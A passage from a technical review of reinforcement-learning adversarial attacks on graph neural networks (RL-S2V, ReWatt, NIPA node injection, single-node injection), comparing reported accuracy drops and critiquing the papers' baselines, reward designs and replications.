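The policy worked almost as well on test set II. For graphs of 40 to 50 nodes and four rounds, it lowered accuracy from 98.67% to 58.00%, while random edits lowered it to 86.00%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the victim makes consistent mistakes, which a policy can learn from some graphs and exploit on others. However, the graphs in both sets came from the same random generator, which makes this an easy case for transfer.

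In two of the published examples, RL-S2V added an edge between two nodes four steps apart in the same component. The number of components stayed the same, but the classifier's prediction dropped from two to one in one example and from three to two in the other. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, attacked the same kind of classifier with their own method and found that successful edits often closed a ring. Rings are rare in these random graphs, so the classifier was probably trained on few of them.

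Wan and colleagues also re-ran RL-S2V on the smallest graphs, with a single edit allowed. Its final result was close to the published one, but random search was a very strong competitor. The 2018 random baseline made one random edit per graph and queried the victim once, whereas Wan and colleagues allowed random search up to 400 queries per graph. A 20-node graph has only 190 node pairs, so 400 queries are enough to try nearly every possible edit. RL-S2V needed far more queries in total because it had to train its policy first, and it took about 1.5 hours with a graphics processor or 12 hours without one.

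### Deleting one edge near a target node

For node classification the victim was a GCN, and the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target. Dai and colleagues used three citation graphs, Cora, Citeseer (3,327 papers) and Pubmed (19,717 papers), and the e-commerce graph Finance. The nodes of Finance are buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the classifier has to separate normal from abnormal transactions. Each citation graph had 1,000 targets in test set I and 500 in test set II, while Finance had 812 and 800.

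They also ran an exhaustive search, which tries every allowed deletion for every target. No attacker with the same budget can do better, so we can measure any other attack by the share of the possible damage it achieved:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after the attack}}{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after exhaustive search}}.$$

On test set I of Cora, accuracy was 81.0% before the attack, 71.2% after RL-S2V and 70.7% after exhaustive search. RL-S2V therefore caused about 95% ($9.8/10.3$) of the largest possible drop in accuracy. Random deletion lowered accuracy to 78.5%, which is about 24% of the largest possible drop.

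| Test set | Dataset | Before | Random | RL-S2V | Exhaustive | Random's share | RL-S2V's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (queries) | Citeseer | 71.60% | 67.60% | 62.70% | 62.50% | 44% | 98% |
| I (queries) | Cora | 81.00% | 78.50% | 71.20% | 70.70% | 24% | 95% |
| I (queries) | Pubmed | 79.90% | 79.00% | 72.80% | 71.80% | 11% | 88% |
| I (queries) | Finance | 88.67% | 87.44% | 85.43% | 85.22% | 36% | 94% |
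| II (no queries) | Citeseer | 72.60% | 68.00% | 66.00% | 62.60% | 46% | 66% |
| II (no queries) | Cora | 80.20% | 78.40% | 75.00% | 70.80% | 19% | 55% |
| II (no queries) | Pubmed | 80.40% | 79.00% | 74.00% | 71.00% | 15% | 68% |
| II (no queries) | Finance | 91.88% | 90.75% | 89.10% | 88.88% | 38% | 93% |

We can learn little about reinforcement learning from the results on test set I, impressive as they look, because the attacker has only one edge to delete and so no later reward to plan for. The only sequential part left is RL-S2V's choice of the edge's two endpoints, one after the other.

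The attacker also has few options. A Cora paper with four neighbours, each with three further neighbours, has 16 edges within two steps. An attacker who can query the victim model can try deleting each one and will find a deletion that works if one exists. RL-S2V learned from the victim's predictions on these same targets and still missed a working deletion for a few of them.

RL-S2V also needs a lot of training. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports training it for 100,000 steps on each dataset, and separately for each budget up to five edges. The training ran against a surrogate GCN, so it used no queries to the victim. If each step had required one, 100,000 steps would have meant 100 queries for each of 1,000 targets.

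The other attacks came about as close to the maximum on the citation graphs. On Cora, GradArgmax, which uses the victim's gradients, achieved 94% of the possible damage and GeneticAlg 95%. GradArgmax does much better here than on whole graphs, where the pooling step blurs its gradient. On Finance it achieved only 68%, against 94% for RL-S2V, so an attack that uses gradients can do worse than one that uses labels.

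The learned policy's benefit is on test set II, where the attacker can't query the GCN about its targets. Deleting one edge could make the GCN misclassify 47 more of the 500 Cora papers in that set. RL-S2V caused 26 of those 47 errors, and random deletion caused 9. On Finance, RL-S2V came close to the maximum, which was only 24 of 800 transactions.

I would put more weight on these transfer results if random deletion weren't the only baseline. Wan and colleagues describe an older heuristic, DICE, which deletes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes. An attacker who knows or can guess the classes of a target's neighbours could apply the deletion half without any training. Dai and colleagues did not compare RL-S2V with a rule of this kind, so part of its 55% on Cora may come from simply removing a neighbour of the target's own class.

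### Why only one edge, and what happens with more

Dai and colleagues limited the attack to one edge because they worried that deleting two could change a node's true label. An exhaustive attack with two edits would have reduced the classifier's accuracy to 60% or lower.

Reinforcement learning has little advantage here, because a budget small enough to preserve the true label is also small enough for exhaustive search. Even with two deletions, the 16 edges in the example above give only 120 combinations. Sequential planning is more useful when the budget is larger or when the attacker can also add edges, since the number of candidates then grows with the whole graph.

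Larger budgets did not favour RL-S2V in practice. In *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) attacked whole-graph classifiers by adding one, two or three edges. They tested two victim models, a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, on five datasets of molecules and proteins. The table shows in how many of the ten combinations of dataset and victim RL-S2V lowered accuracy more than random edits did.

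| Edges changed | Graphs used in training | Unseen graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

When it could change only one edge, RL-S2V beat random edits in almost every test, including on graphs it had never seen. With two or three edges, it usually lost to random edits on unseen graphs. Some of the margins were tiny, but on unseen graphs from ENZYMES, a protein dataset, changing three random edges lowered the GCN's accuracy from 69.17% to 54.25%, while changing three edges chosen by RL-S2V lowered it only to 61.67%.

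RL-S2V's policy did worst in the setting where planning was supposed to help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because Q-learning works less well as the horizon grows. Another possible cause is that RL-S2V's networks don't receive the number of edits remaining.

Choosing several edits at once also seems to work better. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2022) chose all the edges together, using the victim's scores as feedback. For a fair comparison, they gave RL-S2V a reward based on the same scores. RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to reach a similar success rate, and with equal queries its success rate was 10 to 20 points lower.

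### ReWatt: moving an edge instead of adding or deleting one

ReWatt, the next attempt to improve on RL-S2V, changed both the action and the reward. Ma, Wang and colleagues first described it in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (2019) and published a revised version as *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring* (2021). It is an evasion attack on whole-graph classifiers in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels. Its only action is a rewiring, in which the attacker picks a node $a$, deletes its edge to a neighbour $b$, and connects $a$ to a node $c$ that was exactly two steps away.

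The five-paper toy graph, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–4 and 4–5, shows why this can help, although the toy concerns one node and ReWatt attacks whole graphs. Of the 21 pairs of edits possible under RL-S2V's distance rule, only deleting 1–2 and adding 1–4 succeeded. That pair is also a single rewiring, with paper 1 as $a$. The graph allows only ten rewirings, so a random one has a one in ten chance of succeeding.

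Ma and colleagues chose rewiring mainly because it is harder to notice. It leaves the number of edges and the total degree unchanged. Darvariu and colleagues describe it as preserving the degrees of the nodes, but only $a$ keeps its degree, since $b$ loses an edge and $c$ gains one.

Ma and colleagues also analyse the graph's Laplacian matrix, which has the node degrees on its diagonal and −1 for every edge. Its eigenvalues capture large-scale properties of the graph, such as how hard it is to cut into pieces. To a first approximation, a rewiring changes the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by

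$$\Delta\lambda_i=(x_i[a]-x_i[c])^2-(x_i[a]-x_i[b])^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda_i$. The first term comes from the added edge and the second from the deleted one, so they partly cancel. The entries of $x_i$ differ little between nearby nodes when $\lambda_i$ is small, and for this reason $c$ has to be within two steps of $a$.

To check this, Ma and colleagues took the graphs that ReWatt had successfully attacked in REDDIT-MULTI-12K, a collection of graphs of online discussions, and applied the same number of ordinary additions and deletions to each. Rewiring raised the average number of components from 2.6 to 3.02, and ordinary edits raised it to 5.2. This comparison probably overstates ReWatt's advantage. Adding an edge never splits a graph, so the ordinary edits must have included many deletions, yet Ma and colleagues say that RL-S2V mostly adds edges.

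#### The reward and the policy

ReWatt queries the victim after every rewiring and ends the episode as soon as the label changes. The reward for each step is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the label differs from the original prediction,}\\ -1/K & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the maximum number of rewirings, which can be a fixed number or a percentage of the graph's edges. If $K=4$ and the third rewiring succeeds, the total is $-0.25-0.25+1=0.5$. Success on the first rewiring would earn 1, and failure after all four earns −1. The attacker therefore has a reason to succeed early, whereas RL-S2V always uses its full budget.

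This reward still doesn't measure partial progress, since a rewiring that almost changes the graph's predicted label gets the same −1/K as a useless one. The extra feedback also requires more queries, up to $K$ per episode, compared with one for RL-S2V.

The policy splits each rewiring into three choices. One network selects an edge, another selects which end of that edge is $a$, and a third selects $c$ from the nodes two steps from $a$. All three use representations from a GCN. ReWatt trains them by policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that led to a high total reward.

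#### How much better ReWatt did

Ma and colleagues compared the two attacks on REDDIT-MULTI-12K, the similar REDDIT-MULTI-5K, and IMDB-MULTI, a set of small networks of film actors. Both attacks targeted a three-layer GCN. Since a rewiring changes two edges, they allowed RL-S2V $2K$ edits for every $K$ rewirings by ReWatt. Each cell gives the share of test graphs whose label changed, for ReWatt and then RL-S2V.

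| Dataset | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 14.4% / 9.46% | 21.6% / 18.5% | 23.4% / 21.1% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 8.99% / 4.49% | 16.9% / 16.9% | 18.0% / 18.0% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 22.3% / 2.00% | 22.3% / 6.00% | 22.6% / 3.33% |

The advantage is modest on the two Reddit datasets. REDDIT-MULTI-5K has about 100 test graphs, so the gap at $K=1$ is four or five graphs, and the attacks tie at larger budgets. The difference is large only on IMDB-MULTI, where RL-S2V did little better than random rewiring, which succeeded on 1.33% to 1.66% of graphs. RL-S2V's success rate there also fell when its budget rose from four edits to six.

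RL-S2V could have made any of ReWatt's rewirings with two edits, so its best possible attack was at least as good as ReWatt's. Its lower scores must come from how it searches and learns. Ma and colleagues offer two explanations.

One possible explanation for ReWatt's lead is that RL-S2V adds too many edges. RL-S2V picks two nodes, then deletes the edge between them if there is one and adds an edge if there isn't. Most pairs in a sparse graph have no edge, so it usually adds one. ReWatt always makes one addition and one deletion. This explanation is plausible for the Reddit graphs, which average 391 nodes and 457 edges in REDDIT-MULTI-12K and 509 nodes and 595 edges in REDDIT-MULTI-5K. It doesn't explain IMDB-MULTI, where ReWatt's lead is largest. Those graphs average 13 nodes and 66 edges, and a 13-node graph can have at most 78 edges.

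The other explanation is that ReWatt gets a reward after each rewiring, while RL-S2V gets one only at the end of an episode. To support this, Ma and colleagues replaced the −1/K penalty with a fixed −0.5, and on REDDIT-MULTI-12K, with rewirings capped at 3% of the edges, success fell from 36.5% to 31.1%. That experiment compares two sizes of penalty, so it doesn't test whether feedback at every step works better than feedback only at the end. ReWatt and RL-S2V also differ in their learning rules and networks, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

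ReWatt also gained almost nothing from extra rewirings on IMDB-MULTI, where it changed the labels of 22.3% of the graphs with one rewiring and 22.6% with three. On that dataset, the policy had learned how to make the three choices inside a single rewiring.

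## NIPA poisons the training graph with fake nodes (2019 to 2020)

NIPA, short for node injection poisoning attack, adds fake nodes to a graph before anyone trains a classifier on it. A Q-learning agent decides which nodes the fake ones connect to and which class labels they carry. NIPA aims to lower the classifier's accuracy across the whole graph, whereas RL-S2V tries to change one prediction of an already trained classifier.

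Sun, Wang and colleagues first described NIPA in a 2019 preprint, *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, and published it at the Web Conference in April 2020 as *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections*. The two versions report the same accuracies and standard deviations but describe the agent's reward differently. This section follows the published version and notes where the preprint differs.

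### Why fake nodes instead of edited edges

To edit friendships between existing members of Facebook or Twitter, an attacker has to break into the database or persuade particular members to add and drop friends. An attacker who creates fake accounts doesn't have to do either. Sun and colleagues give the example of a financial platform such as Alipay, where a classifier rates how risky each user is. An attacker signs up fake accounts and sends friend requests to real users, some of whom accept because they want more connections. When the platform next trains its classifier, the training graph includes the fake accounts, and the classifier may misjudge the real users linked to them.

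The argument about cost is convincing, but NIPA assumes the agent can connect each fake node to any neighbours it chooses. This is realistic for citation networks, since nobody needs permission to cite a paper, but optimistic for social networks, where users can reject friend requests.

### A classifier trained on the poisoned graph

Let $V_A$ be the fake nodes, $E_A$ their edges and $T_A$ their labels, and let $G'$ be the graph after the attacker has added them. The attacker looks for

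$$\max_{E_A,\,T_A}\ \sum_{v_j\in U}\mathbb{1}\big[f_{\theta^*}(G')_j\neq y_j\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{v_i\in T\cup V_A}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\,y_i\big),\qquad |E_A|\le\Delta.$$

The outer level counts mistakes on the unlabelled nodes $U$. The inner level trains the classifier on the poisoned graph, using the genuine labelled nodes $T$ and the fake nodes, whose labels $y_i$ the attacker has made up. So the attacker affects the classifier both through the edges that carry information between nodes and through false training examples. The maximum isn't taken over the fake nodes' features, because NIPA doesn't optimise them.

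An attacker usually won't know the true labels of the nodes in $U$, so Sun and colleagues take two substitutes from Zügner and Günnemann. One counts mistakes on the labelled nodes, and the other treats a classifier's predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their true labels.

The five-paper toy graph can show how poisoning works if its classifier has to learn the cutoff between "theory" and "neural networks". The classifier still adds up the values of a paper and its neighbours, giving papers 1 to 5 totals of 1, 2, −1, −3 and −2. It now learns the cutoff from two labelled papers, paper 2 (theory) and paper 4 (neural networks). It puts the cutoff at −0.5, halfway between the lowest labelled theory total and the highest labelled neural-network total, and classifies papers 1, 3 and 5 correctly.

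Now an attacker adds paper 6, gives it the average value of the others (−0.2), links it to paper 4 and labels it "theory". Paper 6 has a total of −1.2, and paper 4's total falls to −3.2. The cutoff moves to −2.2, and the classifier predicts "theory" for papers 3 and 5, even though neither is linked to paper 6 and their totals haven't changed. If the attacker had labelled paper 6 "neural networks", the cutoff would have moved to 0.4 and all three predictions would have stayed correct. The attack's effect depends on the combination of a fake node's edges and label, so NIPA chooses both.

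### The decision process and its size

NIPA starts from a graph that already contains the fake nodes, which have random labels and no edges. The state is the current poisoned graph together with the fake nodes' current labels. In each action, the agent picks a fake node, picks a second node (genuine or fake) to connect it to, and sets the first node's label. The episode ends once the agent has added $\Delta$ edges.

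The budget follows from a rule meant to keep the attack inconspicuous. If the fake nodes make up a fraction $r$ of the original number of nodes $|V|$, the attacker may add

$$\Delta=r\cdot|V|\cdot\overline{\deg}(V)$$

edges, where $\overline{\deg}(V)$ is the average degree of the clean graph. This gives the fake nodes about as many edges each as the genuine ones.

Cora-ML, one of the three test graphs, is a citation graph with 2,810 papers, 7,981 edges and seven classes, so its average degree is $2\times7{,}981/2{,}810\approx5.7$. At $r=0.01$ the attacker gets 28 fake nodes and about 160 edges. The first choice has 28 options, the second has 2,838 (counting a fake node's pairing with itself) and the third has 7. Evaluating every combination would require $28\times2{,}838\times7\approx556{,}000$ scores per action. Making the choices one after another, as RL-S2V does for the two ends of an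 edge, reduces this to $28+2{,}838+7=2{,}873$.

An episode therefore has 160 actions and 480 choices, a far longer horizon than in any RL-S2V experiment. The agent also sets a fake node's label every time it adds an edge. Each fake node gets between five and six edges on average, and only the last label the agent gives it remains in the finished graph.

### The reward

A single reward of ±1 at the end of 160 actions would give the agent almost no guidance, so NIPA gives one after every action. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the current poisoned graph and computes the model's error $\mathcal{A}_t$ on a set of nodes with known labels. The reward is +1 if the latest action raised this error and −1 if the error fell or stayed the same.

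Sun and colleagues considered using the error itself as the reward, but it barely changes from one edge to the next, which they expected to make training unstable. They report that the ±1 reward was effective in preliminary experiments.

This reward depends on whether the error rose, not on how much it rose. Suppose four edges change the surrogate's mistakes by +1, +1, +1 and −10. The rewards add up to +2, although the surrogate makes seven fewer mistakes. If the changes are +20, 0, 0 and 0, the rewards add up to −2. The agent therefore learns to raise the error often, which is related to the objective but isn't the same.

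The reward is probably noisy too. Two GCNs trained on the same graph from different random starting weights rarely make exactly the same mistakes. Adding one edge to a graph with 8,000 edges has a small effect by comparison, so some of the rewards must reflect randomness in training.

The two versions differ on which nodes the attacker checks. In the preprint, $\mathcal{A}_t$ counts mistakes on a validation set, labelled nodes that the surrogate doesn't train on. In the published paper, it counts mistakes on "the training set". Both versions report the same numbers, so only one description can match the experiments. The validation set seems more plausible, because a GCN normally fits its few training labels closely and its mistakes on them would carry little information. The independent implementation of NIPA in DeepRobust also uses the validation set.

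Sun and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.9, so a reward 22 edges in the future counts for about a tenth of an immediate one, and a reward at the far end of the 160-edge episode counts for practically nothing. The agent therefore plans perhaps ten or twenty edges ahead.

### Three Q-networks and the training loop

NIPA uses structure2vec, the same graph neural network as RL-S2V, to compute an embedding $e(v)$ for each node of the poisoned graph. The embedding of the whole graph is the average over all nodes. A small two-layer network encodes the fake labels, and $e(s)$ stands for the embedding of the whole state. Three further networks then score the choices:

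$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{(1)}(s,a^{(1)})&=W^{(1)}_1\,\sigma\big(W^{(1)}_2\,[e(s),\,e(v_{a^{(1)}})]\big)\\
Q^{(2)}(s,a^{(1)},a^{(2)})&=W^{(2)}_1\,\sigma\big(W^{(2)}_2\,[e(s),\,e(v_{a^{(1)}}),\,e(v_{a^{(2)}})]\big)\\
Q^{(3)}(s,a^{(1)},a^{(3)})&=W^{(3)}_1\,\sigma\big(W^{(3)}_2\,[e(s),\,e(v_{a^{(1)}}),\,e(T_{a^{(3)}})]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

$Q^{(1)}$ scores fake nodes, $Q^{(2)}$ scores partners for the chosen fake node, and $Q^{(3)}$ scores labels for that node. The notation is the same as for RL-S2V.

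The label network doesn't receive the partner the agent has just picked. Sun and colleagues reason that the label belongs to the fake node and so isn't directly related to its new neighbour. But in the toy example, the "theory" label did damage only because paper 6 was linked to a neural-network paper, which suggests that the best label does depend on the neighbour. Earlier edges reach $Q^{(3)}$ through the graph embedding, so the agent can correct a label on a later visit to the same node.

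The paper also gives one loss for the complete three-part action and doesn't explain how to divide it among the three networks. RL-S2V sets the value of each choice to the best value of the next one. If NIPA did this with the formulas above, the value of a partner would be $\max_{a^{(3)}}Q^{(3)}(s,a^{(1)},a^{(3)})$, which is the same for every partner, so $Q^{(2)}$ would learn nothing about which partner to choose. DeepRobust avoids this problem by adding the edge to the graph before the agent chooses the label, so the state given to $Q^{(3)}$ already reflects the choice of partner.

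One training step goes as follows.

1. The agent computes the state embedding and makes the three choices, picking at random with a small probability $\epsilon$, as RL-S2V does.
2. The attacker adds the edge, updates the label, retrains the surrogate and computes the reward.
3. The attacker stores the step for experience replay and draws a random batch of stored steps.
4. The attacker adjusts the networks to reduce $\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2$ on that batch.

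$\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the networks, which stabilises training. The attacker also clips the error to between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues chose Q-learning over advantage actor-critic because they found it more stable in preliminary experiments. Dai and colleagues gave the same reason, and neither group published numbers to support it.

NIPA's output is the poisoned graph itself. Sun and colleagues don't test whether an agent trained on one graph can poison another, so the evidence on NIPA only shows how well Q-learning searches for an attack on one particular graph. RL-S2V's more interesting results came from targets it hadn't trained on, and NIPA has no equivalent.

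### Feedback from the attacker's own model

All of NIPA's feedback comes from the surrogate, since the victim model in a poisoning attack hasn't been trained yet. RL-S2V is "black-box" in a different sense, because its ±1 reward comes from the victim's predicted label. NIPA needs no queries to the victim but much more data: the entire graph, all node features and the genuine training labels.

Sun and colleagues use GCNs for both the surrogate and the victim. They stress that the two are different models, because the attacker usually doesn't know what the graph's owner will train. But their experiments cover only an attacker who has guessed the architecture correctly.

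The attacker owns the surrogate and has access to its gradients, so the usual argument for reinforcement learning, that it works without gradients, doesn't apply here. Sun and colleagues instead argue that adding edges one by one is naturally a sequence of decisions, that the choices are discrete, and that a deep network can capture the complicated way a graph's structure affects the classifier.

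Retraining makes this feedback slow to compute. At 1% injection on Cora-ML, each episode requires about 160 trainings of the surrogate, compared with one query per episode for RL-S2V. At 10% it requires about 1,600. The paper doesn't report running times or the number of episodes. DeepRobust's version also refits the classifier after every added edge, and the library's example script, *test nipa*, sets the number of episodes to 10,000. If every episode used the full budget, that would be 1.6 million trainings at 1% injection, or about 18 days at one second each.

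A greedy gradient attack in the style of Zügner and Günnemann would need about one training run per edge, or 160 in total, because each run gives a gradient for all candidate edges at once. It might do less damage, though. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) adapted that attack to fake nodes, and injecting 5% fake nodes into Cora-ML lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 85.36% to 85.29%.

### How much accuracy fell

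Sun and colleagues tested NIPA on Cora-ML, Citeseer (2,110 papers after they removed disconnected parts) and Pubmed (19,717 papers). They call the third dataset DBLP in the text but Pubmed in the tables, and the number of nodes matches Pubmed. They used labels from 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation, and measured accuracy on the other 80%, averaged over five random splits.

They compared four other attacks, all with the same number of fake nodes and the same edge budget:

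- **Random** wires the fake nodes to each other at the density of the clean graph, then spends the rest of the budget on random edges to genuine nodes. With 28 fake nodes on Cora-ML, the first step produces about one edge.
- **Preferential** favours partners that already have many edges.
- **FGA** (fast gradient attack) starts from the graph that the preferential attack produced, then adds and removes edges according to the gradient of a GCN's loss.
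- **NIPA-w/o** is NIPA without the choice of labels.

All four give the fake nodes random labels. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in percent after adding fake nodes equal to 1% or 10% of the graph's nodes.

| Attack | Cora-ML, 1% | Cora-ML, 10% | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 10% | Pubmed, 1% | Pubmed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.38 | 85.38 | 77.30 | 77.30 | 85.55 | 85.55 |
| Random | 84.01 | 75.64 | 75.82 | 71.47 | 84.91 | 77.02 |
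| Preferential | 82.72 | 77.38 | 75.78 | 68.14 | 84.87 | 76.21 |
| FGA | 82.05 | 76.23 | 71.29 | 66.88 | 84.20 | 75.49 |
| NIPA-w/o | 80.42 | 72.06 | 71.90 | 63.01 | 84.12 | 70.42 |
| NIPA | 79.02 | 69.81 | 70.10 | 62.02 | 82.42 | 69.01 |

NIPA did the most damage in every column, and also at 2% and 5%. On Cora-ML at 1%, it lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 1.4 for random injection. NIPA's attack caused about 143 more mistakes among 2,248 test papers, or 0.9 per fake edge. At 10%, it lowered accuracy by 15.6 points, but the edge budget was ten times as large and each edge caused only about 0.2 mistakes. Random injection alone lowered accuracy by 9.7 points at that level, so most of the damage no longer depended on careful choices.

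FGA is the only baseline that uses gradients, and it's weak. At 10% on Cora-ML it did worse than random edges, although Sun and colleagues write that it beats the random and preferential attacks. It starts with a preferential wiring, which links fake nodes to the best-connected papers, and Fang and colleagues point out that these are harder to influence. It also uses the gradient of an ordinary GCN loss, and nothing in the description suggests that it accounts for the retraining.

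#### How much the labels add

NIPA and NIPA-w/o differ only in whether the attack optimises the labels. Optimising them lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 to 2.3 points across the three datasets and four injection levels. The effect is probably real, since it has the same direction in all twelve comparisons, but it is modest, and each gap is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. Sun and colleagues conclude that optimising the labels is necessary, which seems too strong.

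Most of NIPA's advantage over random injection comes from how it chooses edges. On Cora-ML at 1%, choosing the edges added 3.6 points and choosing the labels added another 1.4.

### More edges per fake node, and sparser graphs

Two further experiments on Citeseer and Cora-ML used fake nodes at 1% and 2%, though the preprint's text says 10% and 20% for the first. In that experiment, Sun and colleagues raised the average degree of the fake nodes from 3 to 10, and accuracy fell sharply. They explain that a fake node with more links can spread more false information. But the edge budget grows with the degree, from 84 edges to 280 for 28 fake nodes, so the experiment shows that more edges do more damage. It doesn't show whether a few well-connected fake nodes work better than many sparsely connected ones.

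The plots for this experiment also seem to have their labels switched. The one marked Cora-ML goes up only to 74%, while Cora-ML is at 79% with 1% fake nodes in the main results. The one marked Citeseer covers 68% to 84%, which would fit Cora-ML.

In the other experiment, they randomly deleted between 0 and 90% of the clean graph's edges before the attack. NIPA became more effective as the graph got sparser, because a GCN combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, and a fake neighbour has more influence when there are fewer genuine ones. If all nodes have similar degrees, a fake neighbour supplies about one seventh of the sum for a paper with five genuine neighbours, and one third for a paper with only one. Real graphs contain many nodes with only one neighbour, so an attacker doesn't need an unusually sparse graph to find vulnerable nodes.

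This explanation assumes that the fake nodes are still in the graph when the classifier makes its predictions. Sun and colleagues write in the published paper that the nodes "only appear in training phase", which could mean they were removed before testing. In that case, all the damage would come from badly trained weights, as with papers 3 and 5 in the toy example. Another copy of the paper, *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, says only that the poisoning happens before training. The objective evaluates the classifier on the poisoned graph $G'$, so the fake nodes probably stayed.

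### What the fake nodes look like

NIPA gives every fake node the average feature vector of the clean graph plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in each feature. Sun and colleagues describe these features as similar to the genuine ones and leave a better method of generating them to future work.

The fake nodes' features aren't very similar to real ones. Citeseer has 3,703 word indicators, each 0 or 1, so a paper containing 30 of the words has a feature vector of length $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$. The noise vector alone has a length of about $\sqrt{3{,}703}\approx61$, and nearly half of a fake paper's word indicators would be negative. Fang and colleagues also object that the noise may dominate the features of fake nodes because genuine features are so sparse. A simple check of the value range would catch these nodes even if their degrees looked natural.

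The noise and the false labels may also cause much of the damage by themselves. Fang and colleagues used the same Cora-ML graph as the NIPA paper, with the same training, validation and test split and nearly the same clean accuracy, but gave their fake nodes realistic features. At 5% injection, five adapted attacks that chose their edges deliberately, including Nettack, lowered the GCN's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and their own genetic algorithm lowered it by 4.5. In the NIPA paper, injecting 5% fake nodes with noisy features, random labels and random edges lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, more than any of the five adapted attacks.

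The share of false labels helps explain this. Cora-ML has 281 genuine training nodes in this setup. A 10% injection adds 281 fake nodes, all of which join the training set, so the attacker supplies half of the training labels. Even a 1% injection gives the attacker 9% of them. The injection rate makes the attack sound much smaller than it is because it is a share of all nodes, not of training nodes.

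It's also doubtful that an attacker could set the labels. On a payment platform, for example, the owner decides which accounts count as risky. Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues (2023) argue in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* that an attacker has no control over labelling, and that fake nodes that look like outliers are likely to be found and removed. In their attack, NICKI, fake nodes imitate the features and connections of one class so that whoever labels the data will assign them to it. NIPA-w/o is more realistic than NIPA, but the attacker still supplies random labels for the fake nodes in the training set.

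### Later comparisons, and a missing implementation

Sun and colleagues compared NIPA with only a few attacks. They left out RL-S2V and Nettack because those attacks change links between existing nodes. It would have helped to include a random search that tries many edges and labels, keeps those that raise the error most, and uses as many surrogate trainings as NIPA. Without it, the results show that NIPA beats attacks that hardly search at all, but not that learned values are better than trial and error with the same computation.

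Later researchers did not settle this because no official code for NIPA is available. Fang and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) also left it out, and added that adapting NIPA to attack already trained classifiers would require redesigning its decision process.

Sharma and colleagues did include NIPA, using DeepRobust's implementation. They attacked the papers of one class in Cora, injecting fake nodes equal to 3% to 15% of a class. The GCN classified 81.9% of the target papers correctly on the clean graph, and between 74.7% and 79.9% after NIPA. Adding more fake nodes didn't make NIPA more effective, and at 15% it did exactly as well as random injection. On Citeseer the classifier was slightly more accurate after NIPA than before. NICKI, which follows gradients through a surrogate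 that it retrains at every iteration, lowered accuracy on the Cora targets to 39.8%. The version of NICKI that disguises its fake nodes did less damage but still beat NIPA on Cora at every budget.

That looks like a serious failure to replicate NIPA, but it may reflect problems in the code more than in the method. DeepRobust's example script prints a warning that NIPA "is not ready" and that its developers haven't reproduced the published performance. A GitHub user, mmdhhhh, reported in *Issues related to graph injection attacks on NIPA* that the code appears to take its list of fake nodes from the numbering of the original graph, and a maintainer agreed that there was a bug. If Sharma and colleagues' copy contained the bug, their NIPA may have been adding edges between genuine papers. They also measured NIPA on a single class, although it was built to lower overall accuracy.

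NIPA's published results are therefore the best available evidence of what it can do, and they come from large budgets. Its smallest attack on Cora-ML uses 28 nodes and 160 edges. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) allows one node with one edge per target, and under that budget NIPA did about as well as random choices on Citeseer. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) questions whether NIPA's way of generating features is practical, and also tests a variant in which another method supplies the features and NIPA only chooses the edges.

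## One injected node with one edge, from G-NIA to G2A2C (2021 to 2023)

From 2021, several groups studied attacks with a much smaller budget than NIPA's. After the victim model has been trained, the attacker adds one node per target and joins it to the graph by one edge. In a social network, this is a single new follower, which neither the user nor the platform is likely to notice. The attacker chooses only the new node's features and which existing node it connects to.

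### How far one new neighbour can move a target

The GCN of Kipf and Welling gives neighbour $j$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ in node $i$'s sum, where each degree includes the node's connection to itself. An injected node with one edge therefore counts as degree 2. A target that had $d$ edges before the attack has $d+1$ afterwards and counts as degree $d+2$, so the injected node enters its sum with weight

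$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(d+2)}}.$$

The table compares a target that had 2 neighbours with one that had 48, assuming that every existing neighbour has four edges.

| Weight in the target's sum | $d=2$ | $d=48$ |
|---|---|---|
| Injected node | 0.354 | 0.100 |
| Target's own features | 0.250 | 0.020 |
| Existing neighbours, all together | 0.447 | 3.036 |
| Injected node's share of the total | 34% | 3% |

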